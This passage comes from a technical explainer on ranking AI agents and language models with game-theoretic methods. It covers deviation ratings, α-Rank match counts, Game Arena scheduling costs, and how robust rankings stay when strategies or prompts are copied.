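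A strategy that the mediator never recommends has no payoff rating. Marris and colleagues therefore relax the equilibrium condition slightly, which gives every strategy some probability. They tested the method on the results of the 20 clubs in the 2018/19 Premier League football season, modelled as a three-player game in which one player picks the home club, one picks the away club, and one bets on whether the home or away side will win. Leicester and Crystal Palace, two mid-table clubs, ranked highest as away teams.

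Copying a strategy can also change the ratings here, because the copy adds profiles to the game and the maximum-entropy rule spreads probability over them, which gives the copied strategy more weight. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) solve this by selecting the players' gains from deviating instead of selecting an equilibrium. A strategy's deviation rating is what its player would gain by always playing it instead of obeying the mediator. No gain is positive at a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the highest possible rating is zero.

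1. Find the distribution over profiles that makes the largest gain of any player from any strategy as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that stop this largest gain from going lower.
3. Hold those ratings fixed and repeat for the remaining strategies.

In the restaurant game, the mediator ends up tossing a coin to send both friends to the Italian restaurant or both to the Thai one, which gives each friend an average payoff of 3/2. Alice would average 1 by always going Italian and 1/2 by always going Thai, so Italian has a rating of −1/2 for her and Thai has a rating of −1. Bob's ratings are the same with the restaurants swapped.

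Suppose Bob's list contains three identical Thai options. If Alice rates her options by their average payoff over Bob's list, Italian falls from 1 to 1/2 and Thai rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the order flips. Her deviation ratings stay at −1/2 and −1, because the mediator can't create any new combination of gains by splitting the Thai probability among the copies.

Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings always exist, are unique, and never place a strategy below one that it matches or beats whatever the other players do. The ratings are unique because of the rule for selecting an equilibrium, and other equilibria of the same game can give different ratings. For example, sending both friends to the Italian restaurant every time is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it would give Bob's Italian option the higher rating.

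| Method | Game | Input | Effect of copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elo | Two players, win or lose | Results of the matches played | Ratings can shift |
| Nash averaging | Two players, zero-sum | s² results | None |
| Payoff rating | Any | n · s^n payoffs | Ratings can shift |
| Deviation rating | Any | n · s^n payoffs | None |
| α-Rank | Any | n · s^n payoffs | Ratings can shift |

Computing deviation ratings for n players with s agents each takes at most n · s linear programs, each with one unknown per profile. For two players with 100 agents each, that is up to 200 programs with 10,000 unknowns each. For ten players with ten agents each, it is up to 100 programs with 10^10 unknowns each. If all ten players have the same role, merging equivalent profiles reduces the unknowns to 92,378 per program. The no-regret methods from the section on correlated equilibria would need far fewer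 payoffs, but the equilibrium they reach depends on the learning rule and the run, so they don't produce a unique rating.

### How many matches the table needs

All these methods take the payoff table as known, but in an empirical game each entry is an average of noisy results. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many matches α-Rank needs at very large α, where only the direction of each payoff difference matters. Let Δ be the smallest difference between a player's payoffs from two strategies against the same opponents. With payoffs between 0 and 1, every comparison comes out right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of matches per profile exceeds

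2 ln(2n · s^n/δ)/Δ².

The table uses Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Players | Agents per player | Matches per profile | Matches in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,700 | 27 million |
| 5 | 10 | 3,400 | 340 million |
| 10 | 10 | 5,800 | 5.8 × 10^13 |

The number of matches per profile grows slowly, so almost all of the growth in the total comes from the number of profiles. If the smallest difference is 0.01 instead of 0.1, every figure is a hundred times larger. This method can never resolve exact ties.

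For ordinary values of α, Rowland and colleagues' guarantee is far weaker. It contains a factor of about 10^19 for a game with only nine profiles. Their experiments needed far fewer matches. About 1,000 per profile gave reasonably accurate rankings in a simulated soccer game with ten agents and a three-player poker game with three agents per player.

Nobody knows Δ in advance, so they also propose an adaptive method. It keeps a confidence interval around each payoff and plays more matches only where two intervals it needs to compare still overlap. In the soccer game, the strict versions reached the limit of 100,000 matches without settling all 900 comparisons. In randomly generated games, versions with looser intervals needed about a tenth as many matches as the others and still made few errors.

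Deviation ratings depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If every payoff is within 0.05 of its true value, each gain from deviating is within 0.1, so the highest rating is also within 0.1. This argument doesn't cover the lower ratings, which come from later programs that take the earlier results as fixed.

Playing more matches reduces random error, but it doesn't fix mistakes in how answers are recorded or analyzed. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects earlier results for seven language models. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it had recorded a default move as the model's choice. One analysis had also compared the models with the wrong equilibrium.

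### Leaderboards of pairwise comparisons

Most rankings of language models come from comparisons of two models at a time. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of models, but running the matches can still be expensive. Google DeepMind and Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models there with a version of Elo that gives each game equal weight. Playing every pair up to a fixed limit, usually 40 matches, would have taken 384,200 matches and cost $3.8 million. Its scheduler assigns fewer matches to a pair once the fitted ratings make the order of the two models clear, which cut the total to 147,015 matches and $1.4 million.

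In a test on an earlier chess tournament of 18 models with complete results, the scheduler needed 1,462 of the 6,120 matches and found the correct top five in every run. Spreading the same number of matches evenly found them in only 55% of runs.

The saving depends on one number describing each model's strength, an assumption Plomecka and colleagues list as a limitation. In the example with two copies of C, the fitted ratings would put B above A with growing confidence, and the scheduler would run fewer matches between A and B even though A wins almost all of them. With forty matches, the standard error on a win rate is also about 0.08, too large to detect a weak cycle between closely matched models.

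Two models with similar overall ratings can also differ widely in individual games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating in the first release, 247 and 243. Opus 5 won most of the board games between them, while Sol won at bargaining and beat Opus 5 at poker by 118 matches to 82. Still, the overall ranking was fairly robust. Under six other ways of combining the games, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five.

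*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compared methods that choose at each step which agents and tasks to sample next. Elo consistently reduced the ranking error efficiently, so its known problems with copies and cycles don't mean it will do badly on every data set. A newer method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, did about as well as Elo on synthetic data and clearly better on real Atari results.

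Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested what happens to language models when someone does add copies. They used 17 models and 500 prompts from a public benchmark, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge pairs of answers. Three players take part in their game:

- The "king" player picks a model and earns more the better its answer compares with the rebel's.
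- The "rebel" player picks a model to beat the king's, and gets the lowest payoff for picking the same one.
- The prompt player picks a prompt and earns more the more clearly it separates the two answers.

The game is general-sum, so Liu and colleagues had to choose among equilibria. For Nash equilibrium, they followed the path from even mixing described in the section on the number of players. Copies of a strategy shift the path's starting point. If a player has one option A and four copies of B, even mixing gives B a total probability of 4/5. They therefore replaced ordinary entropy with a measure that counts similar strategies as one. They used the same measure to pick a coarse correlated equilibrium.

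On the original prompts, the new equilibrium rankings were close to Elo, with a few models moving by one or two places. Liu and colleagues then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model fell well down the Elo ranking with 250 extra prompts, but stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. This protection disappeared when they went back to ordinary entropy. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its first place may reflect a preference for its own style, as they acknowledge, but the test of invariance doesn't depend on that.

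Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to LiveBench, which scores models on 18 tasks. Two players each pick a model, and a third picks a task and earns the difference between their scores. Averages and Elo gave nearly identical rankings. Deviation ratings tied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for first place, because each was particularly good at a different task. A similar game based on Atari scores ranked the human 7th of 20, compared with 18th by average score. The human does poorly on most Atari games but relatively well on some that defeat the programs.

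*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) presents a method in which the equilibrium varies with the kind of prompt. On RouterBench, a data set of language models' answers, the estimated winners largely matched an approximation of the true ones, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro won more often in mathematics than elsewhere.

### Games with many seats

Liu and colleagues and Marris and colleagues each built three-player games for language models, but the tables for these games come from much smaller data. Liu and colleagues' table has 500 × 17 × 17 = 144,500 profiles, and adding an eighteenth model would take 8,500 new comparisons. Marris and colleagues' LiveBench table needs only 18 scores per model, because the rest can be calculated by subtraction. Neither table has the exponential growth that caused the dispute over α-Rank, because neither game has more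 than two models in the same interaction.

That changes when several models play in the same match. With 39 models and five seats in the same role, there are 962,598 combinations. At 40 matches each and Game Arena's average of about $10 per match, playing every combination in a single game would cost over $370 million.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest in which language-model agents dealt with others whose interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted with theirs. The organisers ranked the agents by Elo and by several voting rules, which don't need a full table. In one set of results, Elo and three voting rules agreed on the order of the top three. In another, counting each run of a match as a separate election produced a different winner.

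Equilibrium ratings have so far been tried on small games of this kind. Marris and colleagues started with eight random policies per player and replaced the lowest-rated quarter in each round. In three-player Kuhn poker, where eight policies per player give 512 profiles, both average ratings and deviation ratings brought the policies closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In Sheriff, a two-player general-sum bargaining game, only deviation ratings did.

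### What a claim of scalability has to state

Marris and colleagues conclude that standard software can compute deviation ratings in polynomial time. This is correct, but anyone who wants to rank agents in a 20-player game also needs to know:

- *The input.* It is the finished payoff table, with n · s^n numbers.
- *Which quantity grows.* The time is polynomial in the number of agents per player but exponential in the number of players.
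- *Who pays for the table.* Someone has to simulate the matches or pay for the judgements, and this can cost far more than computing the ranking.
- *The error.* A bound on the payoffs may not give a bound on the ranking, as the jump in Nash averaging shows, and it doesn't cover mistakes in the software that records the results.
- *The agents covered.* Protection against copies doesn't extend to new agents, so scissors would still change a ranking of only rock and paper.

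For a game with five roles and ten agents for each, a complete claim might be: "Given the payoff table, computing deviation ratings requires solving at most 50 linear programs with 100,000 unknowns each. Filling in the table takes about 340 million matches. With 95% probability, every payoff is then within 0.05 of its true value and the highest rating is within 0.1. The ratings apply to these 50 agents and to mixtures of them."
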